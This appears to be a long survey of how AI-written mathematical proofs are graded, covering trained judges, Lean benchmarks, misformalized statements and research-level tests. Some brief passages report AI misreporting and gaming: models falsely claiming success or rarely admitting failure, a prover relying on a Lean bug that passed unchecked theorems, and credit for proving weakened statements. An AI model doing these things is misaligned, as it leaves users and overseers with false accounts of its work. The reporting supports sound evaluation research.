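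The team trained the judge by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a reward reinforces its better attempts. A judge rewarded only for the right verdict could guess between "valid" and "invalid" and be right half the time. Final answers have the same weakness as a test of proofs, because a model can get them right without valid reasoning. The team therefore made the reward depend on the explanation as well: 1 for finding all the relevant errors, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones, 0.5 for the right verdict with a poor explanation, and 0 for the wrong verdict.

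They then added more expert labels, bringing the total to about 2,000. Most of the new labels were for invalid proofs, so the grader learned to reject too many proofs. To balance this, the team had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' suggested corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repairs. GPT-5.5, which has the best score on ProverBench, therefore had a small influence on the grader that scored it, although nothing indicates that it benefited.

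Finally, the grader reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. The table shows the effect of each change on 94 proofs from VerifierBench that the team kept out of training.

| Version of the grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the explanation too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
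| With more expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| With eight readings | 79.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs in this set and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones. The trained grader did better on both measures.

The last row shows that the grader nearly always repeats its verdict on a valid proof. If each of the eight readings independently accepted a valid proof with probability 81.4%, all eight would accept it only 19% of the time, but they actually do so 79.4% of the time. The same consistency limits the benefit of rereading invalid proofs. Eight independent readings would catch almost every error, but the grader still accepts 15% of the invalid proofs because it misses the same flaw every time.

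Using different models as judges may not solve this. *LeanPRM* (2026) tested four models on 200 proofs, half of them correct, and asked them to judge every step. GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) labelled all the steps correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all four would have failed on about one proof, but they all failed on 26. Some of the labels might be wrong, since they depend partly on another language model, but more likely the four models share many blind spots.

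### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

Anyone who knows a grader's error rates can estimate how many proofs were really valid. If v is the share of a model's proofs that are valid, the observed score is v × TPR + (1 − v)(1 − TNR), and solving for v gives

v = (observed score − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

This correction raises GPT-5.5's ProverBench scores from 64.5% and 48.9% to about 77% and 53%. The corrected scores are rough calculations from the published figures. Kong and colleagues don't correct their scores.

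The corrected numbers are only illustrative, because the error rates come from proofs the team chose for being hard to judge. The grader should make fewer mistakes on ordinary proofs, so the correction should be smaller.

The test was also small. The two percentages match 27 of 34 valid proofs and 51 of 60 invalid ones, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90% for valid proofs and from 74% to 92% for invalid ones. Across these ranges, GPT-5.5's corrected qualifying-exam score could be anywhere from 36% to 74%.

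The formula also shows why a grader must be able to reject bad proofs. If the grader had the same rates as Claude Opus 4.8 on VerifierBench, a model with no valid proofs would score 62%, and one with only valid proofs would score 96%. Every model would fall within that narrow range, and even the worst would appear to prove most theorems.

### Do better provers make better judges?

Kong and colleagues tested whether models that are better at writing proofs are also better at checking them. They compared eleven models on 31 qualifying-exam problems that appear in both halves of AdvancedMathBench. They measured how similar the writing and checking rankings were with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

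Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a correlation of 0.784), but they tended to reject more valid proofs too (a correlation of −0.492 with the true positive rate). As a result, the correlation between proof writing and balanced F1 was only 0.214. GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs on these problems but accepted only 53.3% of the valid proofs it judged. GLM-5.2 ranked in the middle for proof writing but had the highest balanced F1. With only eleven models, chance could explain the two weaker correlations but probably not the 0.784.

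One explanation is that solving a problem teaches a model which steps are hard, and so where a bad proof is likely to be flawed. Another is that stronger models are stricter, which would make them reject more proofs, both valid and invalid. The negative correlation with the true positive rate suggests that strictness is at least part of the explanation.

Separate evidence supports the first explanation. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had o3 grade contest proofs out of 7 without any supporting material. On problems that o3 couldn't solve well itself, its grades were 1.4 points too high on average.

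### Partial credit

Those grades come from a dataset of 435 proofs by three models, covering 145 contest problems. It is called ProofBench but is unrelated to Vals AI's benchmark of Lean proofs. Five experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. Each problem has its own marking scheme, which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted from the reference solution. For one problem about the roots of a polynomial, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. A solution that stops after the first of those steps gets at most 3. The experts could depart from the scheme when a proof used a different valid method. For the 41% of proofs graded by more than one expert, the grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

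Language models grade proofs much more accurately when they have a marking scheme. Without any supporting material, o3's grades differed from the experts' by an average of 1.68 points. The difference fell to 1.33 with a reference solution, 1.07 with a marking scheme and 0.96 with both. In one case, o3 gave a proof 7 points and called it essentially correct, but with the extra material it found that a crucial inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements of this kind, and 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors.

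The reference solution helped more here than in the Open Proof Corpus, perhaps because partial credit requires the judge to assess how far a failed attempt got. A judge that only checks whether a proof is valid can stop at the first serious error.

Finer grades are especially useful for choosing among several attempts. Ma and colleagues used o3 to generate 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then compared how well different judges picked the best one. The proofs picked by a judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48 points. The average rose to 4.14 when the judge graded out of 7 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have achieved. But an average of 4.14 still includes many incomplete proofs, which earn partial credit without establishing the theorem.

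### Differences between correct proofs

Two valid proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in how useful they are to a reader. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared models on 382 contest problems using five measures: how concise their proofs are, how little calculation they need, how simple the ideas are, how varied a model's methods are, and whether it can use a requested method. They compared two models only on problems that both solved correctly.

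Conciseness was measured by having a language model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the argument, then comparing the two lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. It often restated the goal and repeated the result before giving the final answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs but solved 72.0% of the problems, compared with 93.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

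Accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the ability to use a requested method, which is unsurprising because an attempt counts only if it is correct. It correlated at between 0.2 and 0.4 with the other four measures, so a benchmark that only checks validity is a poor guide to which model's proofs are pleasant to read. Shorter or simpler proofs aren't always better, though, since a student may need details that an expert would skip.

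Correctness has to come first in such comparisons. Including incorrect solutions usually lowered the relative standing of the most accurate models and raised that of weaker ones, because a wrong argument can be short and simple by leaving out the hard part. Asking for brevity can also make models skip steps that their proofs need. Under the strongest instruction to be concise, this lowered the median model's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points and the worst-affected model's by 31.7.

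## Machine-checked proofs at graduate level

Lean checks proofs automatically, so scores don't depend on a judge, which is the main source of doubt about scores for written proofs. But the model also has to express its argument in code. In March 2026, the best model on Vals AI's benchmark of graduate-level Lean problems solved a third of them, and by the end of October four systems had perfect scores on a revised version. Scores are lower on other Lean tests from the same year, mainly because those tests don't let models test their code, require theory missing from Lean's math library, Mathlib, or make the model write the formal statement itself.

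### From a problem to an accepted proof

One sample problem for ProofBench, from a textbook by Wheeden and Zygmund, asks for a bounded continuous function f on the positive real numbers that tends to 0 as x grows but does not belong to Lᵖ for any p > 0. A function f belongs to Lᵖ if |f|ᵖ has a finite integral, so f has to shrink slowly enough that the integral of |f|ᵖ is infinite for every p > 0.

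The model receives the problem both in words and in Lean. In a slightly shortened form, the Lean statement is:

```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory Filter Set

theorem slow_decay :
    ∃ f : ℝ → ℝ, ContinuousOn f (Ioi 0) ∧
      (∃ M, ∀ x ∈ Ioi 0, |f x| ≤ M) ∧
      Tendsto f atTop (nhds 0) ∧
      ∀ p : ℝ, 0 < p →
        ¬ MemLp f (ENNReal.ofReal p) (volume.restrict (Ioi 0)) := by
  sorry
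```

Here "Ioi 0" is the interval of positive numbers, the "Tendsto" line means f(x) tends to 0, and "MemLp" is Mathlib's definition of belonging to Lᵖ. "ENNReal.ofReal" converts p from a real number to an extended non-negative real number, a separate type that includes infinity. Conversions like this never appear in a written proof, but they cause many errors in Lean.

The model has up to 40 turns to replace the "sorry". It can search Mathlib with a tool called Loogle, and it can run any Lean code and read the error messages and any unproved goals. In the version that Ravi and colleagues described in March, it could make up to six such calls per turn. The model can submit a final proof only once, using a third tool. It submits only the body of the proof, so it has to prove any intermediate results there.

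An accepted proof of this problem uses f(x) = 1/log(x + 2). The first three conditions are easy and take 15 lines of Lean. The last takes 42 lines and relies on a Mathlib theorem that bounds the logarithm by any positive power. For x > 2, this theorem gives

(log(x + 2))ᵖ ≤ (2p)ᵖ √(x + 2) ≤ (2p)ᵖ x,

and therefore 1/x ≤ (2p)ᵖ f(x)ᵖ. If f belonged to Lᵖ, the right-hand side would have a finite integral from 2 to infinity, and so would 1/x. But the integral of 1/x is infinite, which is another theorem in Mathlib.

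A student could write this argument in a few lines. The Lean version is longer because it has to include proofs of many small facts, such as that log(x + 2) is positive, which justifies dividing by it.

### The rise on ProofBench

In the March paper, Claude Opus 4.5 came first, solving 33.5% of 200 problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 18.5%. The table shows some of the results as of 29 October 2026 on version 1.1, which has 100 private problems.

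| Entrant | Score | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 5m 48s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 5m 51s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 | 7m 58s |
| AlephProver (Logical Intelligence) | 100% | $9.35 | 18m 28s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | $1.71 | 5m 08s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99% | $0.78 | 6m 20s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91% | $0.47 | 8m 16s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 preview | 26% | $0.78 | 14m 49s |

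Vals AI warns that these scores are not comparable with those from earlier versions. None of the models in the March paper appears on the October leaderboard, so the published scores don't show how much the revision affected results. But the revision can't account for most of the rise, because Google's models alone went from 26% to 99% on version 1.1.

The leaders are effectively tied, since the difference between 99% and 100% is one problem and Vals AI ran nearly every entrant only once. A system that solves 97% of problems like these would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

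Vals AI's page is out of date on one problem, an exercise from Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry*. The exercise is to prove that when a hypersurface cuts an affine variety without containing it, every irreducible component of the intersection has dimension one less than the variety. For instance, a plane cuts a curved surface in curves. According to the page, no language model has proved this, and only two specialised systems have, AlephProver and Harmonic's Aristotle. But the three Claude models have perfect scores, so they must have proved it too.

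The exercise was hard for the specialised systems. Aristotle wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory before proving it. AlephProver failed four times with a limit of $75 and succeeded only after Vals AI raised the limit to $500. That proof cost $113, about twice the total cost of running Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 100 problems.

Aristotle's overall score, 86%, is harder to compare with the others because Aristotle runs in its own harness and Vals AI could not turn off its web search. Aristotle used web search on 60 of the problems and solved all 40 on which it did not. Epoch AI stores Aristotle's result but leaves it off its leaderboard chart.

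### Written proofs and Lean proofs by the same models

In 2025, models were much better at writing proofs in ordinary language than in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two for the Open Proof Corpus, using part of PutnamBench, which pairs Putnam problems with Lean statements. Because the Lean statements include the final answer when there is one, the researchers also gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked in ordinary language. Gemini wrote valid proofs for almost 83% of the problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2, the best open model for writing Lean proofs, solved fewer than 19%.

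This comparison uses the best available model for each kind of proof, so it doesn't show how much worse a single model does in Lean. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested three models on both kinds of proof. The benchmark has 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying exams. Experts wrote the Lean statements, and three other experts translated each one back into ordinary mathematics to check its meaning.

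The table shows the percentage of theorems that each model proved. The models had one attempt at each written proof. For Lean, a theorem counts as proved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and the figures are estimates from 32 attempts.

| Model | Written, undergraduate | Written, qualifying exam | Lean, undergraduate | Lean, qualifying exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 75 | 0.4 | 0 |
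| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 66 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 | 42 | 0.3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 graded the written proofs, but its mistakes can't explain a gap this large. On VerifierBench it accepted about 27% of invalid proofs. If it did the same here and accepted every valid proof, GLM-5.1 would still have valid written proofs for about 86% of the undergraduate theorems and 66% of the others.

The best scores in Lean were also low. GPT-5.5 proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the qualifying-exam theorems with eight attempts each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 13% and 5%.

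In MA-ProofBench, models have to write the whole proof in one pass of at most 32,000 tokens, without searching Mathlib or using feedback from Lean to correct errors. The scores therefore measure how well a model writes Lean from memory, which even experienced Lean users rarely have to do.

### How Lean proofs fail

Pu and colleagues sorted a sample of the failed proofs into four types:

- The model uses a name that doesn't exist in Mathlib. In a proof that log |x| is harmonic on the plane without the origin, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote "HarmonicOn", but Mathlib's name is "HarmonicOnNhd".
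- The model uses an object of the wrong type, such as a real number where Lean expects an extended non-negative one.
- The proof is unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined the right function for one problem, then wrote "sorry" where it should have proved that the function was continuous.
- The code breaks Lean's rules of syntax. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the standard argument for a theorem about convex sets but named a variable λ, a symbol that Lean reserves for defining functions.

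The most common failures were wrong names and unfinished proofs. On the qualifying-exam theorems, 80 of the failures sampled from Gemini 3.1 Pro were unfinished proofs.

Some of these failed proofs would also have been invalid on paper. In the paper's example of a type error, the model had to prove a theorem about signed measures, which assign each set a size that may be negative. The total variation |ν| of a signed measure ν adds up its positive and negative parts without letting them cancel. The model set |ν|(B) equal to the absolute value of ν(B), and Lean rejected this because the two sides have different types. The equation is also false in general. If B consists of two points, one of size 1 and the other of size −1, then ν(B) is 0 and |ν|(B) is 2. Counting Lean's error messages therefore doesn't show how many of the arguments were sound.

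A pair of proofs from the March paper gives a clearer case of an error that comes from Lean alone. The problem concerns a finitely additive measure μ with finite total size, for which μ(Bₙ) tends to 0 whenever the sets Bₙ shrink to the empty set. The task is to prove that μ is countably additive. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both split a union of disjoint sets A₀, A₁, A₂, … into the first n sets and the remainder Bₙ, so that

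μ(A₀ ∪ A₁ ∪ …) = μ(A₀) + … + μ(Aₙ₋₁) + μ(Bₙ).

As n grows, the last term tends to 0 and the sum of the others tends to the left-hand side, as required. Lean accepted Claude's proof. It rejected Gemini's, which is equally good on paper, because the final step applied theorems about real numbers to values of Lean's separate type for non-negative real numbers.

Search tools can help a model find the right names, but Ravi and colleagues found that models sometimes searched many times for a lemma that doesn't exist, trying variations of the name when they should have changed their approach. Vals AI still saw this in October. In March, running more code correlated modestly with higher scores. By October, the balance between searching and running code no longer predicted a model's score, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 did well with far fewer tool calls than most models.

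Many models also use up their 40 turns without submitting anything, which counts as a failure. The harness shows a turn counter, gives increasingly strong warnings over the last ten turns, and offers only the submission tool on the final turn. DeepSeek V4 still scored 16%, although nearly all the proofs it submitted were valid. Low ProofBench scores are therefore poor evidence of a model's mathematical ability.

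### Testing code before submitting

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much feedback from Lean helps. The benchmark has 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, many of them MIT course notes. Experts wrote the Lean statements, and each task has one or more missing proofs. Models can edit files, search Mathlib, run pieces of code and build the whole project, spending up to $200 on each task.

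For the 230 tasks with a single gap, the researchers had two models write the proof in one pass without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 70.9% to 2.6%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 64.3% to 1.3%. These scores are similar to those on MA-ProofBench, so the lack of feedback is probably the main reason the MA-ProofBench scores are so low.

Writing in one pass also prevents a model from revising its proof or looking anything up. To separate these effects, Arnal and colleagues removed tools one at a time on a sample of 72 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

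| Tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No Mathlib search tool | 44 | 35 |
| Can't run pieces of code | 45 | 36 |
| Can't build the project | 39 | 24 |
| Can't run code or build | 4 | 1 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Removing the search tool made little difference, partly because the models could search through files instead. Removing both ways of testing code was almost as bad as removing every tool, even though the models could still revise their work until their budget ran out.

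With feedback, a model can also tell whether it has succeeded. Across all AutoformBench runs, models correctly reported success or failure in 2,959 of 2,969 final reports, and all ten mistakes were false claims of success. With the written proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, most models almost never admitted failure.

### Theorems that need missing theory

Some Lean tests remain hard even with feedback. Ravi and colleagues kept to problems within Mathlib's scope, but Arnal and colleagues deliberately chose theorems that Mathlib doesn't directly cover, so the model usually has to build some of the theory itself. The table compares the eight models that appear on both leaderboards.

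| Model | ProofBench 1.1 | AutoformBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 61.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 87% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 52.8% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both solved 99 of the 100 ProofBench problems, but their AutoformBench scores are 20 points apart. ProofBench has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models this strong. None of the four systems with perfect ProofBench scores has a result on AutoformBench, so the best AutoformBench score so far probably understates what current systems can achieve.

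The last two models in the table did almost as well on the harder benchmark. One likely reason is ProofBench's limit of 40 turns. On AutoformBench tasks with a single gap, a typical successful run by Gemini 3.7 Flash took more than 130 turns.

GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions show how much theory is missing. The median solution added 319 lines of Lean, the longest added 2,763, and 73% of the solutions introduced new definitions. Supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of the code that the final proofs depended on, and the requested proofs made up the other 6%.

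In the benchmark's standard harness, Claude Opus 5 wrote 442 lines toward a proof of Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where two algebraic curves meet, but stopped with the core of the argument unfinished. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same model wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof. Claude Code's advantage over the whole benchmark was small. The model solved 218 tasks there and 211 in the standard harness.

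Access to the textbook's proof made little difference. At a slightly lower reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, a gap that could be due to chance. The models could usually recall or work out an argument but had more difficulty turning it into Lean.

Models also often stopped too early. Of the 1,369 failed runs by the nine models in the study, only 42 ended because the budget had run out. In the rest, the model ended the run itself. When a model stopped before spending 10% of its budget, the harness usually prompted it to continue, which led to 118 more solutions, including 41 by Gemini 3.7 Flash and 39 by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

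Difficulty varied greatly between sources. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 tasks on high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves. All nine models failed on 59 of the 341 tasks.

### Writing the formal statement

ProofBench, MA-ProofBench and AutoformBench all give the model the theorem statement in Lean. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the model receives a theorem and its proof in ordinary language and has to write both in Lean. The test set, part of a larger collection called LoCoBench, has 771 theorems. The library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, supplied 700 of them, and the other 71 come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. None had a public Lean version.

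A solution has to compile, contain no gaps and state the right theorem. Lean can check only the first two conditions. For the third, two language models each compare the Lean statement with the original in two ways, and all four checks must pass. The table shows the percentage of theorems for which at least one of four attempts succeeded. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| System | Compiles | Right theorem with complete proof |
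|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, one pass | 89.4 | 23.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2 | 41.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 and AIProver | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and AIProver | 98.7 | 62.4 |
| AIProver alone | 94.8 | 36.7 |

The one-pass model got no feedback from Lean, while the agents could test their code. For about half of the theorems, Claude Code wrote code that compiled but never stated the theorem correctly. Its score doesn't change if unfinished proofs also count, so when it stated a theorem correctly, it almost always proved it too.

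AIProver improves on this partly by rewarding the model for stating the right theorem. Its developers trained an open model with 119 billion parameters and repeatedly had another model rewrite its harness. During training, an unfinished proof of the right theorem earned 0.50 points, more than the 0.30 given for a complete proof of an unrelated theorem. The system can work alone or write the Lean code for another agent that does the planning.

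The four checks may make these scores too low. If each check independently rejected 5% of correct statements, about 19% of correct statements would fail at least one. The judges could also accept some wrong statements, which would raise the scores. Still, Jana and colleagues cite a similar gap on *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a separate test of research-level statements, where 61.8% of the best agent's statements compiled but only 11.2% had the right meaning.

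### What Lean guarantees

A proof that Lean accepts establishes only the formal statement, assuming the axioms the proof uses. That statement can differ from the intended one, even when an expert wrote it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a misformalization in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem involved the smallest period N of a sequence, meaning the smallest shift that leaves it unchanged. The formal statement assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period and the hypotheses contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted a short proof of the theorem that had nothing to do with periods.

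Lean's arithmetic causes similar problems. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without an error message.

Some differences from the original are harmless. One of the audit's examples is a linear algebra theorem whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The Lean version is more general but still true, even though Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the assumption essential. Lean includes the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace has a complement. Other changes correct the source. Arnal and colleagues restored two missing factors of ½ in a published formula, and Pu and colleagues fixed a false exam problem by adding the assumption that a set is non-empty.

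The audit covered five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions and found 398 defects that a program could prove. Half of these were in a single dataset whose files declared claims as axioms, so a model could "prove" a claim by citing it. Some of the others are probably duplicates because the versions overlap.

Misformalizations can lower or raise scores. Two models had scored zero on 20 defective problems because the statements were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected them, one model solved three and the other solved two. When a statement is too weak, a model can get credit for proving an easier theorem. Aristotle solved a Lean version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

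The perfect scores on ProofBench are good evidence that none of its 100 private statements is false. They don't rule out statements that are too weak or have contradictory hypotheses, because those are provable too. Automated checks can catch some contradictory hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also used language models to look for statements that were too weak or wrong in other ways, but the models raised many false alarms, so people still have to decide. People have reviewed every ProofBench statement.

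The software around Lean can also have flaws. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let a search command report success when Lean's kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Arnal and colleagues guard against such problems by moving each solution into a fresh copy of the task, checking that the model has not changed the statement or its definitions, and having a second, independently written kernel check the proof.

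ProofBench is more permissive and allows "native_decide", a command that settles a claim by running compiled code and so requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend banning or restricting the command, because known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Vals AI used to reject proofs that relied on it but now accepts them, since it had never told the models not to use the command. The change altered seven models' results by one problem each.

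## Proofs of unpublished and open research problems

Textbook theorems have published proofs, so a model that proves one may be repeating its training data, and neither Lean nor a human grader can detect this. A model's answer to a research question may also be an old solution, because models now search the literature well enough to find one written in different notation. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, therefore propose testing models on questions that arose in mathematicians' own work and whose solutions they have found but not yet posted online. Other evaluators use open problems, which have no known solution.

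### First Proof

In February 2026, Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians published ten questions of this kind, most of them lemmas from larger projects. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, which they encrypted and then released about a week later.

One question concerns graphs, which are networks of vertices joined by edges. If each vertex has a number, each edge contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set S of vertices is ε-light if, for every choice of numbers, the edges with both ends in S contribute at most a fraction ε of the total over all edges. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph with n vertices has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

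The complete graph, which has an edge between every two vertices, shows why we can't guarantee an ε-light set S with more than about εn vertices. If S has s vertices and we assign 1 to one of them, −1 to another, and 0 to every other vertex in the graph, the edges inside S contribute 2s and all the edges together contribute 2n. So S can't be ε-light if s is larger than εn. The hard part is finding out whether some other graph forces the sets to be much smaller. Since the answer is "yes" or "no", only the argument is worth grading.

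The February round was a pilot, open to anyone, with no marking scheme. In preliminary tests with one attempt per question, the best public models struggled with many of the questions. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models, but outsiders couldn't see how the companies got those results.

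For the second batch, in June, the organisers accepted only publicly available models. The entrants were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from academic groups. Experts met for two days to grade the solutions and passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as a journal does when it accepts a paper with minor revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on how one counts borderline cases, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. ProofCouncil is a harness in which an OpenAI model can consult Claude and Gemini models when it is stuck. On one problem, Howlett reports, an AI system carried through a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

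The third batch followed in October, with ten new problems whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. First Proof (2026), by then a non-profit foundation, gave each of five systems 24 hours to work without human help. Thirty referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. The table shows three of the systems.

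| System | Main model | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the other two systems as Siege, which Anthropic built around Claude Opus 5.5, and MerLean, an academic harness that uses GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. At least one system solved each of the ten problems.

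ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be luck, since a system that solves 70% of such problems would solve at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. But ProofCouncil had a similar lead over OpenAI's model in June, so the harness probably does help, though it is expensive. GPT-6 Astra's seven solutions cost about $5 each, while ProofCouncil spent another $1,852 to solve two more problems. Both systems cost less than in June, when ProofCouncil cost $3,200 and OpenAI's model $117.

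Kimi K3, the only open-weight model in the test, made major errors in every solution. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This is surprising, because Kimi K3 solved 87% of the graduate-level Lean problems on ProofBench. The harness may partly explain the poor result, since Kimi K3 was the only model run in Humanize. ProofBench's problems also come from standard material with known proofs.

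The October round introduced negative marks for wrong solutions. If a wrong proof loses as many marks as a right one gains, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be right. On First Proof's chart of the results, only Siege had unsubmitted problems.

The solutions scored lower for writing and citation than for correctness. Referees found the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average mark for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. Some of these proofs would be hard to learn from, and readers might not find out which ideas were already in the literature.

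### Proofs and answers on the same research problems

First Proof grades only proofs, while IMProofBench also has follow-up questions, which let readers compare proof scores with answer scores on closely related material. The current version of IMProofBench, by Schmitt and colleagues, has 77 problems, 23 of which their authors describe as open, and 129 follow-up questions. A model can search the web and run mathematical software while it works on a proof, and the problem's author then grades the proof from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it.

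OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, with complete proofs for an estimated 49% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 46%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had 32%. The best score in 2025 was GPT-5's 22%, on an earlier and smaller set of problems.

These figures are estimates because experts haven't graded every model on every problem. They had graded 39 of GPT-5.4's proofs, while the scores cover 62 problems. Schmitt and colleagues fill the gaps with a statistical model that gives each language model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b. For each score k from 1 to 3,

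P(score k) / P(score k − 1) = exp(θ − b − τₖ),

where τₖ is a threshold that the researchers fit separately for each language model. An able model is therefore more likely to get a high score, especially on an easy problem. The fitted probabilities give an expected score for each missing grade. The choice of problems alone gives the leading scores a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the order of the top two means little. A bug in counting tokens also cut short 5 of GPT-5.4's 39 graded attempts, which may have lowered its score slightly.

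On the 40 problems that have follow-up questions, GPT-5.4 scored 75% for its final answers. The 75% and 49% scores cover different sets of problems, and a follow-up often requires less than the main problem. The main problem about stable graphs, for example, requires a general formula, but its follow-ups require only three particular values of that formula. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't mean that a third of GPT-5.4's right answers lacked a valid proof.

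Answer scores also distinguish the models less well than proof scores do. In a separate comparison of tool settings, GPT-5.2 scored 73.5% on the follow-up questions, almost the same as GPT-5.4, but gave complete proofs for far fewer of the main problems. Across the problems with both kinds of score, the correlation between the two scores was 0.51, slightly higher than in the earlier version of the benchmark.

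Web search raised GPT-5's answer score on the follow-up questions from 51.9% to 60.3%, but adding a code interpreter lowered it to 50.4%. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 treated mathematical questions as programming tasks when it could run code.

Many of the faulty proofs in IMProofBench contained a single wrong claim that made the problem much easier, often introduced as a "well-known result". Several models sometimes independently made the same false simplification, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a proof is right. About 10% of the solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept. The models almost never declined to answer, even on the open problems. GPT-5 solved one of the open problems in December 2025.

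Scores are much higher on *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, which checks only final answers. GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly on single attempts, and only 2 questions remained unsolved after repeated runs. The second figure is a poor measure of reliability, because a model with a 10% chance of getting a question right in any one run has an 88% chance of getting it right at least once in 20 runs. A mathematician with 20 different answers would need an answer key to pick out the right one.

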